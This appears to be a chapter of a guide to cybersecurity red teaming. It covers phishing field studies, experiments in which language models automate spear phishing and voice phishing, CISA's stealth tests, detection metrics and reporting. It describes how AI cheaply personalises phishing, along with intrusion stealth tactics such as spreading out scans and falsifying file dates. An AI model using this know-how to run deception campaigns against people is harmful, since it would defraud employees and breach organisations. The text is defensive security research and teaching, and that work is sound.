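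Defenders, too, may need only one person to report an attack, provided that somebody acts on the report. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, about a tenth of all reports arrived within five minutes of the message and 30 to 40 percent within half an hour. The researchers estimate that if a campaign reached 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, one of them within five minutes "with high probability". That is a little optimistic for eight reports, because if each has a one in ten chance of arriving within five minutes, the chance of at least one early warning is 57 percent. With 25 reports, it is 93 percent.

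Employees didn't tire of reporting over the fifteen months. About 21,000 of them had the reporting button, but software sorted the reports first, and only about one and a half a day needed a person's attention. In the last five months, employees' reports uncovered 252 real phishing campaigns.

A fairly small group seems to do most of the reporting. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, staff reported 5.6 percent of messages. Those who had reported one message reported the next 42.6 percent of the time, against 4.1 percent for everyone else. These are raw figures, so they don't show that reporting once creates a habit. They do suggest that a company should take care not to annoy the people who report, for instance by telling them what became of their reports. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, employees who were told that their report was correct were more likely to report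 again.

Reporting rates, like click rates, depend on the message. Lain and colleagues received 2,538 reports of one simulated message and only 832 of another, although every participant was due to receive both. A red team should therefore also measure the time from the first delivery to the first report, from the first report to a warning or the removal of the message, and, where possible, from the first report to the first click. Rozema and Davis found that in 36 to 55 percent of the combinations of message and training group, somebody reported the message before anybody clicked.

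### Messages and calls made by AI

Phishing attackers used to have to choose between sending one generic message to thousands of people and spending time researching a few people to write to each individually, which is called spear phishing. Experiments since 2023 have tested whether language models remove this trade-off.

SecurityWeek reports an IBM test from 2023 in which 14 percent of recipients clicked on a message written by people and 11 percent on one written by AI. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) described a tool that researched each target and wrote the message without human help. Its messages had a click rate of 54 percent, the same as messages written by human experts, compared with 12 percent for arbitrary phishing messages. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear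 Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), gives the same figures.

The experiment was much too small to establish that AI had caught up with human experts, although people often cite it as proof. It had only 101 participants in four groups, and with about 25 people in each, the margin of error on 54 percent is roughly twenty points in either direction. It did show that the AI messages were clearly better than arbitrary ones.

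*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) has superseded that experiment with a far larger one, which tested 7,741 employees of a German university. A program searched the web for each employee's email address, summarised what it found and wrote a message. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote to 100 employees by hand, with seven minutes for each.

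| Message | Number sent | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 100 | 24.2% |

The human did more than twice as well as the AI, which contradicts the earlier finding of equality, although this was one experienced person writing to a hundred people. The authors also say that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate of generic phishing. That is too generous. Only employees with information online could receive a personalised message, while most of the generic ones went to employees without any. Among employees who did have information online, generic messages had click rates of between 3.3 and 7.6 percent, depending on the message and the amount of information. On a like-for-like comparison, personalisation by AI raised clicks by a factor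 of perhaps one and a half to two. (The press release, BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, gives a factor of 2.4, which in the paper is the human's lead over the AI.)

Other features of the experiment probably made the AI look weaker than it is. Employees knew that an exercise was coming, and the models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, far behind the best models of 2026. The employees with the most information online were the least likely to click, apparently because the models wrote vaguer messages when they had more detail to work with. A stronger model might not have that problem.

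According to SecurityWeek, the security company Hoxhunt found that AI was 31 percent less effective at phishing than its human red team in 2023 and 24 percent more effective by March 2025. *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (Osterman Research, 2025) gives the underlying click rates. The AI's rate didn't improve, going from 2.9 percent to 2.78 percent, while the humans' rate fell from 4.2 percent to 2.25 percent. Employees may have become more careful while the AI improved just enough to keep pace, or the red team's later messages may have been worse, and the rates alone can't show which.

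There is less evidence on voice phishing. Figueiredo and Carvalho (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, built a system from publicly available AI tools that phones people and holds a conversation. They tested it on 240 participants, and many disclosed sensitive information, including some who had been explicitly warned about such calls. Participants in an experiment have less to lose than employees guarding company data, so the study shows that the attack is feasible but not how often it would work on employees.

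### What this changes in the adversary profile

Personalised messages are no longer a reliable sign of a patient or well-funded attacker. Czybik and colleagues spent about three cents per message. At that price, a gang could send a personalised message to each of the insurer's 900 employees for $27. A person taking seven minutes per message would need 105 hours. The bank's adversary profile for a criminal gang should now include personalised messages to whole departments and calls to every agent on the help desk. A few expertly written messages can still be more dangerous, so the profile for a foreign intelligence agency should keep them.

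Personalisation also makes reports harder to use. The company that worked with Lain and colleagues took one reported message and searched for others like it. If every message is different, that search may find nothing, and the blue team has to look for what the messages share, such as the sender or the address behind the link. A red team can send personalised messages to test whether the blue team can still use one report to find the others.

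In such a test, somebody should read each message before it goes out. Czybik and colleagues did this and removed four messages with unsuitable content that the models had probably invented. The control team should also limit the number of recipients, since the red team needs only one working login.

A familiar voice is now poor evidence of who is calling. But calling back on a known number works just as well whether the caller is a person or a machine, so identity checks need less revision than one might expect.

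### Bonuses and health scares

In December 2020 the internet company GoDaddy sent its employees a phishing test that promised a $650 holiday bonus. According to news reports, about 500 people failed it. Many were angry because the company had cut jobs that year. GoDaddy apologised but said the test had imitated real attacks. In August 2024 the University of California, Santa Cruz, sent out a test message about a fictitious case of Ebola on campus. The university apologised for causing needless panic and possibly undermining trust in public health messages.

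GoDaddy's defence is the standard one, that criminals promise money and exploit epidemics, and don't spare people who are short of cash or frightened for their children. A company that tests its staff only with polite messages may learn nothing about how they respond to the messages criminals send.

Attackers' use of cruel messages doesn't by itself justify a red team sending them, since attackers also bribe and threaten people, and rules of engagement forbid red teams to do either. The control team has to consider what a cruel message would reveal that a dull one wouldn't, and the San Diego results suggest very little. The dress code and holiday policy were the two most effective subjects, while a message about evacuating the building got only 10.3 percent to click. A red team that needs a click can get one without frightening anybody. If the purpose is to test the login system or the blue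 team, the subject of the message hardly matters once somebody has clicked.

A cruel message also does lasting damage. Employees who have fallen for a false health warning may hesitate over a real one, and they may resent the security team, which depends on their reports. Even a message that isn't cruel can cause too much confusion. The company that worked with Lain and colleagues had to cancel a simulated fraud in the chief executive's name for this reason.

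The defence is strongest when a company has good reason to expect a particular attack, such as fake bonus notices aimed at its payroll staff. The company can then show employees examples openly and test the payroll procedure with people who have agreed to take part.

### Testing with less deception

An employee can agree in advance to pretend to fall for the red team's message. At a time set by the control team, this insider opens the message on an ordinary work computer, enters the password of a test account and carries on working as normal. Everything that follows is real, including the login checks and the blue team's response. This method still includes the mail filter and the fake login page, which an assumed breach would skip. The insider must keep the secret and so belongs on the control team's list of people who know about the exercise.

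This arrangement can't show how many employees would have clicked or whether others would have reported the message, though the field studies make it reasonable to assume that somebody would have clicked. The control team can still test how reports are handled by having a second insider send one through the usual channel and timing how long it takes for a warning to go out. That test would have exposed the fault at the insurer's help desk without tricking anyone into giving up a password.

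Testers can also ask people to judge messages they know are part of a study. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group rated 35 personalised messages written by AI, and another rated a set of ordinary phishing messages. The personalised messages were rated as more realistic and less suspicious. Such ratings help a red team choose a believable message, but they don't predict click rates, because people looking for deception behave differently from people going through their everyday email.

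Where deception is necessary, the German university's procedure is a good starting point. The staff council, an elected body that represents employees, approved the exercise. Everyone heard beforehand that it would happen in the following weeks, and afterwards that it was over. The university collected only anonymous results and punished nobody. Advance notice probably lowered the click rate somewhat. That matters in a study of how people behave, but much less in a test of what happens after a click.

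To keep participants anonymous, Czybik and colleagues did not record who had clicked, so they could not let anyone withdraw. A red team can't offer full anonymity, because it has to know whose password it is using, and that person will need a new one. The rules of engagement can at least limit those names to the control team and require the final report to describe the employee's role and the control that failed, without identifying the person.

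## Testing detection by staying hidden

To test whether a bank would notice an intruder, a red team has to try to stay hidden, as a stealthy intruder would. A team that makes no effort to hide can still show the bank which of its locks are weak.

Stealth is different from secrecy. The control team keeps a test secret by not telling the blue team about it, while the red team stays hidden by working slowly and doing little that looks out of place. If the red team is noisy, an alarm can end even a secret test within the hour. The bank then knows that the alarm works, but also that a patient spy might not have set it off.

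Stealth also affects what a successful attack means. If the red team copies the bank's marked records after two months of quiet work, the blue team has had two months of chances to stop it, whereas if the red team copies them in a single night, the blue team may have been only twenty minutes away from stopping it.

### Measuring detection

Time to detect is a narrower measure than dwell time. It runs from one action, such as copying a file, until a defender recognises that action as hostile. Time to contain runs from that moment until the intruder can no longer act.

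The results depend heavily on when the clocks start and stop. The insurer took about five days to detect the night-time login. Yet an analyst had opened a ticket on it almost at once, then closed it because they thought the login was part of the backup. If the insurer counted the ticket as a detection, it could report a time of a few minutes. It is more honest to stop the clock only when somebody recognises the activity as an intrusion.

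Containment is harder to judge. The second analyst cut off the maintenance account immediately, but the red team still had an employee's password and the programs it had installed, so by a strict definition the insurer never contained the attack.

In its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins, reports a median dwell time (how long an intruder goes undetected) of 14 days for its 2025 cases, up from 11 days the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days, so a red team that imitates spies and escapes detection for twelve weeks has stayed hidden for less time than the median espionage intrusion. Criminals who break in often pass their access to a second gang, and the median time for that was 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. A test that imitates these criminals should measure the response in minutes, and the red team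 has little reason to stay hidden for months.

These figures include only discovered intrusions, so the true median is probably longer. Defenders also don't always deserve the credit for a short dwell time. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of cases, but in 14 percent the attackers announced their presence, usually because they wanted money.

If a test ends before anyone detects the red team, it gives only a minimum dwell time, the time between intrusion and detection. When the red team has gone undetected for 84 days, the report should give the dwell time as "at least 84 days".

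### What stealth costs

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) distinguishes overt tests, which the IT staff know about, from covert ones. NIST considers covert tests a better guide to everyday security but warns that they are slow and expensive, because testers have to spread out their scans and other actions to avoid attention. Covert testers don't try every control or examine every system, and they usually get in through the most basic weaknesses. NIST found that organisations used overt tests more often.

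The time needed to stay hidden is easy to underestimate. Suppose the red team could scan the insurer's computers in an afternoon but spreads the scan over six weeks to avoid being noticed. That uses up half of a twelve-week test before the team has touched the claims database.

A less obvious drawback is that most alarms go untested, because a quiet team avoids whatever would set them off. If nobody detects the team, the client can't tell whether its defenders would miss any intruder or only a very careful one. One solution is to start quietly and get steadily noisier until the defenders respond. The US cyber agency CISA has done this in several tests.

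### SILENTSHIELD

CISA (2024) published an unusually full account of its 2023 test of a large, unnamed federal civilian agency. CISA calls this type of test SILENTSHIELD. It can search federal networks without getting an agency's permission or giving it advance notice. The red team imitated a foreign state's hackers and aimed to take control of the agency's main network and find routes from there into others. The test took about eight months. The red team attacked in secret for the first five, then worked openly with the defenders for the last three.

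According to CISA, the red team got in by two routes. One was a web server with a publicly known flaw, which the target agency had left unpatched for three months. The team used it to reach a part of the network that ran on Solaris, an operating system for servers. An old backup file and a weak password helped the team take over that whole part, including databases and other sensitive systems. The team stayed there for months but had no passwords for the agency's much larger Windows network.

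The red team told its contacts at the agency about the unpatched server soon after getting in. The agency took more than two weeks to install the available patch, and it did not investigate the affected machines thoroughly enough to uncover the red team, as a proper investigation would have.

The other route was phishing. The red team looked up employees who regularly dealt with the public and wrote to several of them, and one opened a harmful file the team had sent. The team used that person's computer to find a list of passwords that a former employee had left in a shared folder. Two of the passwords were for powerful administrator accounts, and nobody had changed them for more than eight years. The team eventually took over the entire Windows network, including the systems that control access to everything else. The most sensitive servers had no noticeable extra protection.

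From there, the red team used the agency's connections to other federal organisations to get into one of those organisations. Tests seldom cover such routes because the networks have different owners. CISA's legal powers allowed this, but a commercial red team would have needed the other organisation's consent.

Once it had met its first objectives, the red team switched to a wider range of often less sophisticated methods, hoping the defenders would notice. It did not delete the system logs, so investigators could reconstruct what it had done. Even so, nobody asked CISA whether it was behind any suspicious activity. After five months, CISA told the agency's security operations centre, which monitors its networks, that a test was under way.

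CISA writes that the defenders did not detect the red team during the first phase. This is true of the attack as a whole, but several people had seen parts of it. Security software had blocked some of the team's programs, including the first phishing file, but reading the alerts wasn't always part of the staff's daily routine. System administrators spent weeks looking into strange behaviour on the Solaris machines but never told the security operations centre. The red team watched them investigate and moved its programs elsewhere. The targeted agency's forensics specialists wrote a report on the web server break-in, but it didn't cover how far the intruders had gone afterwards.

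CISA drew four lessons from the test:

- The agency had too few controls to prevent or detect an attack. Most of its machines could connect to outside addresses without restriction, for instance, and few barriers separated one part of the network from another.
- It did not collect, keep or analyse its logs well. It kept many of them for only 60 to 90 days, so after five months the records of the first two or three months could already have gone.
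- Bureaucracy and scattered teams slowed the defenders down. The security operations centre could not quickly change its own detection rules, because other departments ran the tools.
- The defenders looked mainly for attack tools they already knew, and so missed other methods.

The test doesn't show how the agency would have fared against an intruder who destroyed the logs, as a real foreign service could have done. The red team did falsify the dates on some files, which misled the analysts about when the breach had happened.

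### Known tools and unusual behaviour

Detection software often works from a list of things that belong to known attackers, such as a particular file or internet address. This takes few resources, and an analyst can usually see from an alert what was found. But an attacker can easily change a file or an address. In the SILENTSHIELD test, the defenders found one of the red team's programs and wrote rules to recognise it. The rules caught several similar programs but none of the six other kinds the team was using.

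CISA also found that the agency's defenders were used to catching their internal red team's usual methods, but a new attacker with different methods got past nearly all their defences. An organisation that hires the same testers every year may be measuring how well its defenders know those testers.

The alternative is to establish what normal activity looks like and investigate departures from it. The agency's defenders had plenty to notice:

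- An account that nobody had used for a long time became active again.
- An ordinary employee's computer requested hundreds of megabytes of information about the network's users and machines.
- Administrator accounts appeared on computers where their owners had no reason to work.
- A fault in one of the red team's programs sent out 8 gigabytes of data in an afternoon.

All of these require the defenders to know what the network normally does, but not to recognise a tool. The insurer's analysts lacked that knowledge when they mistook an intruder for the nightly backup.

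The usual objection to raising alerts for unusual activity is that honest employees often do unusual things. An engineer may work at midnight, or an accountant may download a year of files before an audit. If each one raises an alert, analysts soon stop reading the alerts. CISA thinks lists of forbidden things produce even more false alarms than lists of approved ones, but that depends on somebody keeping the approved list up to date. A sensible organisation uses both kinds of list and most closely watches the machines where little should change, such as those that control everybody's access.

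### The same attack on two organisations

Two recent CISA tests show the effect of too many alerts. CISA attacked a government organisation and a water organisation at the same time with similar methods, and published the results in August 2026. Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* that the red team got into both by phishing.

At the government organisation, the attack set off low- and medium-severity alerts, but nobody acted on them because they were buried among thousands of false alarms, some with a higher severity. The red team knew this because it was reading the security staff's email. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, adds that analysts looked at one set of genuine alerts but marked them as false because they couldn't work out who owned the system or what it did. The organisation had several security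 operations centres that could not see one another's alerts, and no written procedure for passing on a doubtful case.

At the water organisation, three employees clicked a link. The defenders isolated their computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. The red team then switched to an assumed breach, in which the control team gave it the access it would have had if nobody had noticed the clicks. From there, the red team took over the main network. It also reached a machine on the way to the industrial equipment before the defenders detected and isolated it.

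The titles of the two articles are both fair, although they seem to contradict each other. The red team took control of both networks, but at the water organisation it did so only after receiving help. A report that left out the help would have made the two sets of defenders look equally bad. The assumed breach was still worth running because it revealed weaknesses that the quick response would otherwise have hidden.

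### Measurable events

In two other tests, CISA followed a quiet phase with "measurable events", its term for actions meant to provoke a response, such as creating a new administrator account or sending out a large file of fake data. The red team knows exactly when it carried out each action and how a good blue team should have responded, so it can easily recognise a missing response.

CISA (2023) describes the three-month test from 2022 in which a demand for a second proof of identity kept the red team out of one sensitive system. The organisation was hard to break into. The team found no easily exploitable weakness at more than three million internet addresses and could not crack the password of any of 610 service accounts, which programs use to log in, so it resorted to phishing. Two of the first seven people it wrote to let it in, and nobody noticed the team after that.

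The red team then carried out 13 measurable events. Ten drew no reported reaction, but defenders interrupted one attempt to copy information about the whole network and isolated the machine, antivirus software removed a well-known harmful file, and four employees reported a simulated ransomware attack. So CISA was slightly too harsh when it wrote, in a summary that news reports have repeated, that the organisation did not detect the team even when the team tried to provoke a response.

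CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes another three-month test, but this time the defenders acted against the red team. The red team wrote to 13 people, and one of them ran the files it sent. A technical control stopped the files from working, but nobody read the resulting alert. The team then found a way in that seems to have been left over from an outside group's earlier security test. CISA considered this too dangerous to keep secret and officially warned the organisation.

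After the warning, the defenders began searching for intruders. They declared an incident within a week, and over several weeks they removed the red team from all but four machines. They caught it on one important server because someone was using an administrator's key at unusual times and for unusually long periods, which is a good example of detecting behaviour. They did not detect the team on the Windows part of the network. Eventually the red team and the organisation's insiders agreed that the defenders would keep reporting what they saw but stop blocking it, so that the test could continue.

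CISA was right to send the warning, since a criminal could have used the same way in. But the test could then no longer measure how long the defenders would have taken to notice on their own.

The second phase again had 13 events, which CISA combines into twelve entries. Defenders seem to have acted on four of them. In another four, software reacted automatically, for example by stripping a new account of its powers, with no sign that a person had noticed. The remaining four passed unnoticed, at least at first. Some of the events compare as follows:

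| What the red team did | 2022 test | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| Copied details of the network's accounts and computers | Defenders stopped it and isolated the machine | Defenders identified the tool and blocked one of the team's connections for a time |
| Sent out 1 gigabyte of fake sensitive data | No reported reaction | A filter probably stopped the first attempt; a second succeeded, and defenders cut off the machine hours later |
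| Created an administrator of the whole network | No reported reaction | None at first, because the alarm was switched off |
| Used an administrator's account to move between machines | No reported reaction | No reported reaction |
| Put a well-known harmful file on a central server | Antivirus software removed it | Security software removed it |
| Simulated a ransomware attack | Four employees reported it | Two of nine employees reported it, and defenders found every affected machine |

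The tests don't show that defenders improved, because they involved different organisations, and in the later test the defenders had already spent weeks hunting an intruder. CISA also could not see all of their responses. Each event happened only once or twice, so a different analyst on duty might have changed the result. The events are more useful for tracking changes within one organisation, which can repeat them a year later without warning to see which alarms now work.

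Antivirus software removed the well-known harmful file in both tests. As CISA points out, finding such a file on a central server should still trigger an urgent investigation, because somebody must have put it there.

### Turning a miss into a new detection

A list of missed actions doesn't tell the blue team what to repair. For that, the two teams have to go through the attack together, which is the main purpose of purple teaming. The ECB suggests replaying an attack step by step on the live systems, with the red team carrying out each action while the blue team describes what it can see. Its guidance separates several kinds of failure, and CISA's tests supply an example of each:

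| What went wrong | Example | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The blue team's logs had no trace of the action | The SILENTSHIELD agency didn't monitor the internet addresses its machines looked up, because it thought its parent organisation did | Agree who collects these records |
| The logs recorded the action, but nobody detected it | In 2022, nobody reacted to new administrator accounts, which the system logs should have shown | Write a detection rule |
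| An alert appeared, but nobody handled it properly | Analysts at the government organisation marked genuine alerts as false | List who owns each system and whom to call |
| The response didn't work | The SILENTSHIELD administrators investigated where the red team could watch them | Investigate from machines the intruder can't see |
| The response came too late | Defenders cut off a machine hours after the fake data had left | Measure and shorten the time to contain |

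Only one of these requires a new detection rule. A company that buys more detection software after every miss may just add alerts that its analysts will ignore.

When a rule is the right repair, the teams can build it in stages:

1. The red team repeats the action at an agreed time, and the blue team looks for any trace of it.
2. The blue team writes a rule based on that trace, and the red team repeats the action until the alarm works.
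3. The red team achieves the same result in a different way, to check that the rule doesn't merely recognise one tool.
4. The blue team runs the rule during ordinary work for a few weeks and counts the false alarms.

The insurer reached the second stage. Its new alarm detects a maintenance account that logs in at three in the morning, but an intruder could avoid it by logging in at noon. A better rule would raise an alarm whenever a maintenance account reads customer files, because no maintenance job needs to.

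Sometimes the fix is simple. In the later of CISA's two tests with measurable events, the organisation already had an alarm for new network administrators, but somebody had switched it off. When the organisation switched it back on and the red team created another administrator account, the alarm appeared on the monitoring screen.

In the SILENTSHIELD test, CISA's red team met the tested agency's staff every week but deliberately didn't tell them which machines or files it had used, so that they would learn to find an intruder without a list. CISA says, without giving figures, that response times improved measurably and that the new detections uncovered methods the defenders had not known about. But the defenders knew by then that there was an intruder to find, so only another secret test could show whether the improvement lasted.

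Cooperation can also keep a test going when the blue team repeatedly detects the red team. Under what the ECB calls catch-and-release, the blue team reports each suspicious sign to the red team. If the sign came from the test, the blue team records the catch and returns the account or machine to the red team. The ECB warns against the common mistake of pausing after a detection and then resuming with the method the blue team just caught.

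### How many people to deceive

A red team that wants to get in by phishing without being noticed has to decide how many people to write to. Each extra message makes it more likely that someone will click, but also that someone will report the attempt.

Suppose each recipient independently has a 5 percent chance of clicking, a 10 percent chance of reporting the message, and an 85 percent chance of ignoring it. The red team succeeds if at least one person clicks and nobody reports. With *n* recipients, the chance that nobody reports is 0.9ⁿ. That includes the 0.85ⁿ chance that everybody ignores the message, so the red team's chance of success is 0.9ⁿ − 0.85ⁿ.

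For eight recipients, this is 0.430 − 0.272, or about 16 percent, and no other number of recipients gives a higher result. Beyond eight, the growing risk of a report outweighs the extra chance of a click. The table also shows the results if the company doubles its reporting rate or halves its click rate.

| Recipients | 5% click, 10% report | 5% click, 20% report | 2.5% click, 10% report |
|---|---|---|---|
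| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 13.4% | 9.3% | 7.0% |
| 8 | 15.8% | 6.8% | 8.7% |
| 20 | 8.3% | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| 50 | 0.5% | less than 0.01% | 0.4% |

If the reporting rate doubles to 20 percent, the red team's best chance falls to about 9 percent, and only if it limits the mailing to four people. Halving the click rate instead lowers that chance by about as much, but increased reporting helps far more against larger mailings. With 20 recipients, doubling the reporting rate cuts the chance to 0.8 percent, while halving the click rate leaves it above 5 percent. Reporting is also probably easier to improve, since training barely changed click rates in the field studies.

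The model treats all employees as alike and assumes that they don't influence one another, but a message that fits something really happening at work may fool everyone at once. It also assumes that every report leads to action. If the help desk passes on only half of the reports, chosen at random, the effective reporting rate falls to 5 percent, and the red team's best chance rises to about 26 percent. If the help desk passes on none, as at the insurer, writing to more people always helps the attacker.

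The model's most important omission is timing, since it counts a report as a success for the defenders even if it arrives after the click. If employees respond in random order, the first to respond clicks in one case out of three, however many people receive the message. Doubling the reporting rate lowers this to one in five. When the click comes first, a report helps only if the blue team can find and isolate the affected computer before the intruder moves on. The water organisation's defenders did that in 20 minutes or less.

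## Reading the result and acting on it

Red team results are easy to misread because a single test provides very little data and somebody usually wants to use it to settle an argument. A director who hears only that CISA's red team took over the water organisation's main network will think the defenders did badly, but might praise them after hearing only how quickly they isolated the first computers.

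### What a success proves

If the bank's red team copies the marked records, it has proved that at least one path to them existed for that team on those dates, with whatever help it received. This is true even if a policy should have blocked that path.

But the bank can't infer from this success how likely the next attack is to succeed. A team with only a 5 percent chance of reaching the records will sometimes reach them, and this may have been one of those times. The success also doesn't show that the path was the easiest one, or that closing it would keep the team out for more than a day.

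The bank should therefore look at what the attack required. Suppose one team gets the records through a previously unknown software flaw that took a specialist six weeks to find, and another gets them with a password from a shared folder. The second finding is more urgent because far more attackers could repeat that attack.

### What a failure proves

A red team may fail because the defences are good (the explanation the client usually prefers), because the team is weak or short of time, or because the rules kept it away from the weak spots.

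The Pentagon has faced this problem for years. Its test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), reported for the 2018 fiscal year that red teams were finding it harder to break into networks and stay there. It called this encouraging, but estimated that the defences were not improving faster than the attackers. A year later, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* described a widening gap between the abilities of the Pentagon's red teams and those of hostile states. In 2022, DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* still reported shortages of people and resources. The latest edition, DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), again says that red teams are finding it harder to get in and stay in, and that they need more resources.

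Better defences and underfunded attackers would both lead to fewer break-ins, and the published reports don't separate the two. A client can partly separate them by recording how many days the team worked, what it tried, what stopped it each time and what the rules forbade. A bank learns more about its alarms if they stop an experienced team four times in twelve weeks than if two beginners give up after a fortnight.

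### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a red team could make *n* independent attempts, each with the same chance *p* of success. The chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate still reasonably compatible with *n* failures, statisticians set this equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*. This 95 percent upper bound is close to 3/*n* once *n* is more than about twenty.

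| Failures in a row | 3/*n* | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meaningless | 95% |
| 3 | 100% | 63% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

If sixty attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 5 percent. At that rate, an attacker who made sixty more attempts would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

A small chance of success per attempt also becomes a large one over many attempts. If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 2 percent chance per attempt, it is 18 percent after 10 attempts, slightly better than even after 35, and 87 percent after 100. A red team with the same 2 percent chance against a bank has a 30 percent chance of failing 60 times in a row. This effect matters most when attempts take little effort, as they do when software makes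 them.

Real red team attempts break the assumptions behind both formulas:

- **Attempts often fail for the same reason.** If the red team sends one message to sixty employees and the mail filter blocks every copy, the bank has seen one failure, and the upper bound is 95 percent.
- **Conditions change.** The team learns from each attempt, the bank installs updates, and an analyst who has seen one odd login looks harder at the next.
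- **Nobody agrees on what counts as an attempt.** In twelve weeks, a team may try three scenarios, forty messages and nine hundred passwords. Anyone who wants a comforting figure can count the passwords.
- **Other attackers differ from the red team.** The bound applies to more attempts of the same kind by the same people, and a foreign intelligence service may be much better.

Dependence between attempts can also make the second formula overstate the risk, because several attempts that all rely on the same flaw may have no better chance of success than one.

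The formulas are still a useful check on overconfidence, but an ordinary red team test amounts to one to three attempts, which is too few for any statistical method to yield much. Most of the useful information is in the account of what happened during the attempts.

### What a useful report contains

The insurer's report could begin: "Four specialists, starting from outside and without help, copied all fifty marked records within four weeks. An analyst saw one of their logins and mistook it for a backup. Another analyst cut off the account four days after the theft." If it began with only "the red team compromised the company", it would leave out nearly everything the directors need.

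The rest of the report should follow the attack path step by step, with times. For each step, the red team writes down what it did, and the blue team adds what it saw, what it missed and how it responded. The report should include the steps that failed, because the insurer needs to know which defences to keep. It should also list the restrictions on the red team and any help it received.

Each important failure then needs a root cause, a person responsible for the repair, and a date for a retest:

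| What happened | Root cause | Owner | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The help desk thanked two employees for reporting the message, but warned nobody | Its staff had no instructions about whom to tell | Head of the help desk | In one month, an insider reports a test message and the control team times the warning |
| The red team found a maintenance password in an old document | Engineers had nowhere safe to keep shared passwords | Head of IT | In three months, somebody searches the shared drives for passwords |
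| An analyst closed the ticket about the night-time login | Nobody had given the analysts a timetable of the backups | Operations manager | In three months, without warning, a maintenance account reads marked customer files at noon |

The insurer changed the maintenance password as soon as the test ended. That was necessary, but the engineers will probably write the new one in another document if they still have nowhere safe to store it. The Bank of England (2025) warns in its *2025 CBEST Thematic* that quick fixes often leave the underlying weakness in place. The document summarises 13 tests from 2025 under CBEST, the British scheme for testing important financial firms, which is much like TIBER-EU.

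The Bank of England advises firms to plan repairs around reductions in risk and to decide early how they will judge that a finding is closed. "Install the new access software by June" is a poor milestone because the insurer could meet it and still let any employee's account reach the claims database. "No ordinary account can reach the claims database" is better because somebody can check it. Someone besides the owner of a repair should check it.

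A retest should repeat the original step and then, as with a new detection rule, try to get the same result in a different way. That is why the third retest in the table takes place at noon.

Deciding who should carry out the next full test is harder. The Bank of England strongly encourages firms to change providers between CBEST tests, and its supervisors will ask firms that don't to explain why. A new team brings new methods, but if it fails where the old one succeeded, the firm can't tell whether its defences are better or the new team is worse. One solution is to have every team carry out the same measurable events, but otherwise let it attack as it likes.

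### Why red teams fail

A good report is no use if the organisation has set up its red team badly. When the Defense Science Board's chairman called the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best" in 2003, he was introducing a study of what went wrong. The Defense Science Board listed these typical causes of failure:

- The team doesn't take its assignment seriously. Board members who had served on red teams said they had rarely received a clear statement of their objective.
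- It loses its independence, sometimes by trying to guess what the sponsor wants to hear.
- It is too far from the people who make decisions, so nobody uses its findings.
- It has too little contact with the people it is challenging, who dismiss it as one more critic on the sidelines.
- It leaks its findings to outsiders, and decision-makers stop trusting it.
- When it plays an enemy, it thinks like its own side.
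- It lacks the skill or the money to give the defenders an interesting fight.

The board didn't say how common each cause was, so the list is best used as a set of warnings, several of which conflict. A red team that sees the defenders every day will understand their work but may become reluctant to embarrass them. If the two teams never meet, the red team may produce findings the defenders can't use. The board thought much of the difficulty lay in balancing independence against interaction. For a secret test, purple teaming after the attack is the obvious compromise.

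The board thought an organisation's culture was perhaps the most important influence, and noted that the organisations most in need of red teaming were often hostile to it. It advised giving the team a senior protector and a process that requires somebody to consider the team's findings while there is still time to act. It didn't think managers had to accept every finding.

Officials from Joint Forces Command, which developed new ways for the armed services to fight together, told the board that red teams should start before large amounts of money "and therefore egos / careers" had gone into an idea. The board agreed that managers often call in a red team too late, but warned that a heavy-handed attack at the start could kill a promising idea.

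The Air Force's red team judged its success by whether its data had changed a development plan or a purchase. That is better than counting reports, but a team that correctly found a plan sound would score nothing. Checking whether managers recorded a decision on each finding would avoid this problem.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Joint Forces Command had recently provided the best-known example of a red team whose result lost its meaning. In the summer of 2002 it ran Millennium Challenge, a war game that combined real troops with computer simulations. More than 13,500 people took part at 25 locations, according to the command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*. The National Security Archive (2024) puts the cost at $250 million. The game was meant to assess new ideas about fighting, above all "rapid decisive operations".

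Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the enemy force. According to OODA Loop, a security news site, he decided early in the game to strike first, against a fleet of 16 American ships. By most accounts, the strike sank the fleet in the simulation. The organisers restored the ships and carried on.

They also restricted what the enemy could do. The encyclopedia article *Millennium Challenge 2002* reports that Van Riper's side had orders to switch on its anti-aircraft radars so that the Americans could destroy them, and not to fire on aircraft bringing in troops. Van Riper said officials had also made him reveal where some of his units were. According to some reports, he gave up his command in protest. The American side won, and he later called the game "rigged".

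Vice Admiral Marty Mayer of Joint Forces Command replied that Van Riper had been free in some parts of the game and constrained in others so that the experiment and certain exercises could go ahead. A spokesman said the game had properly validated all the major ideas. The final report called the game the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date".

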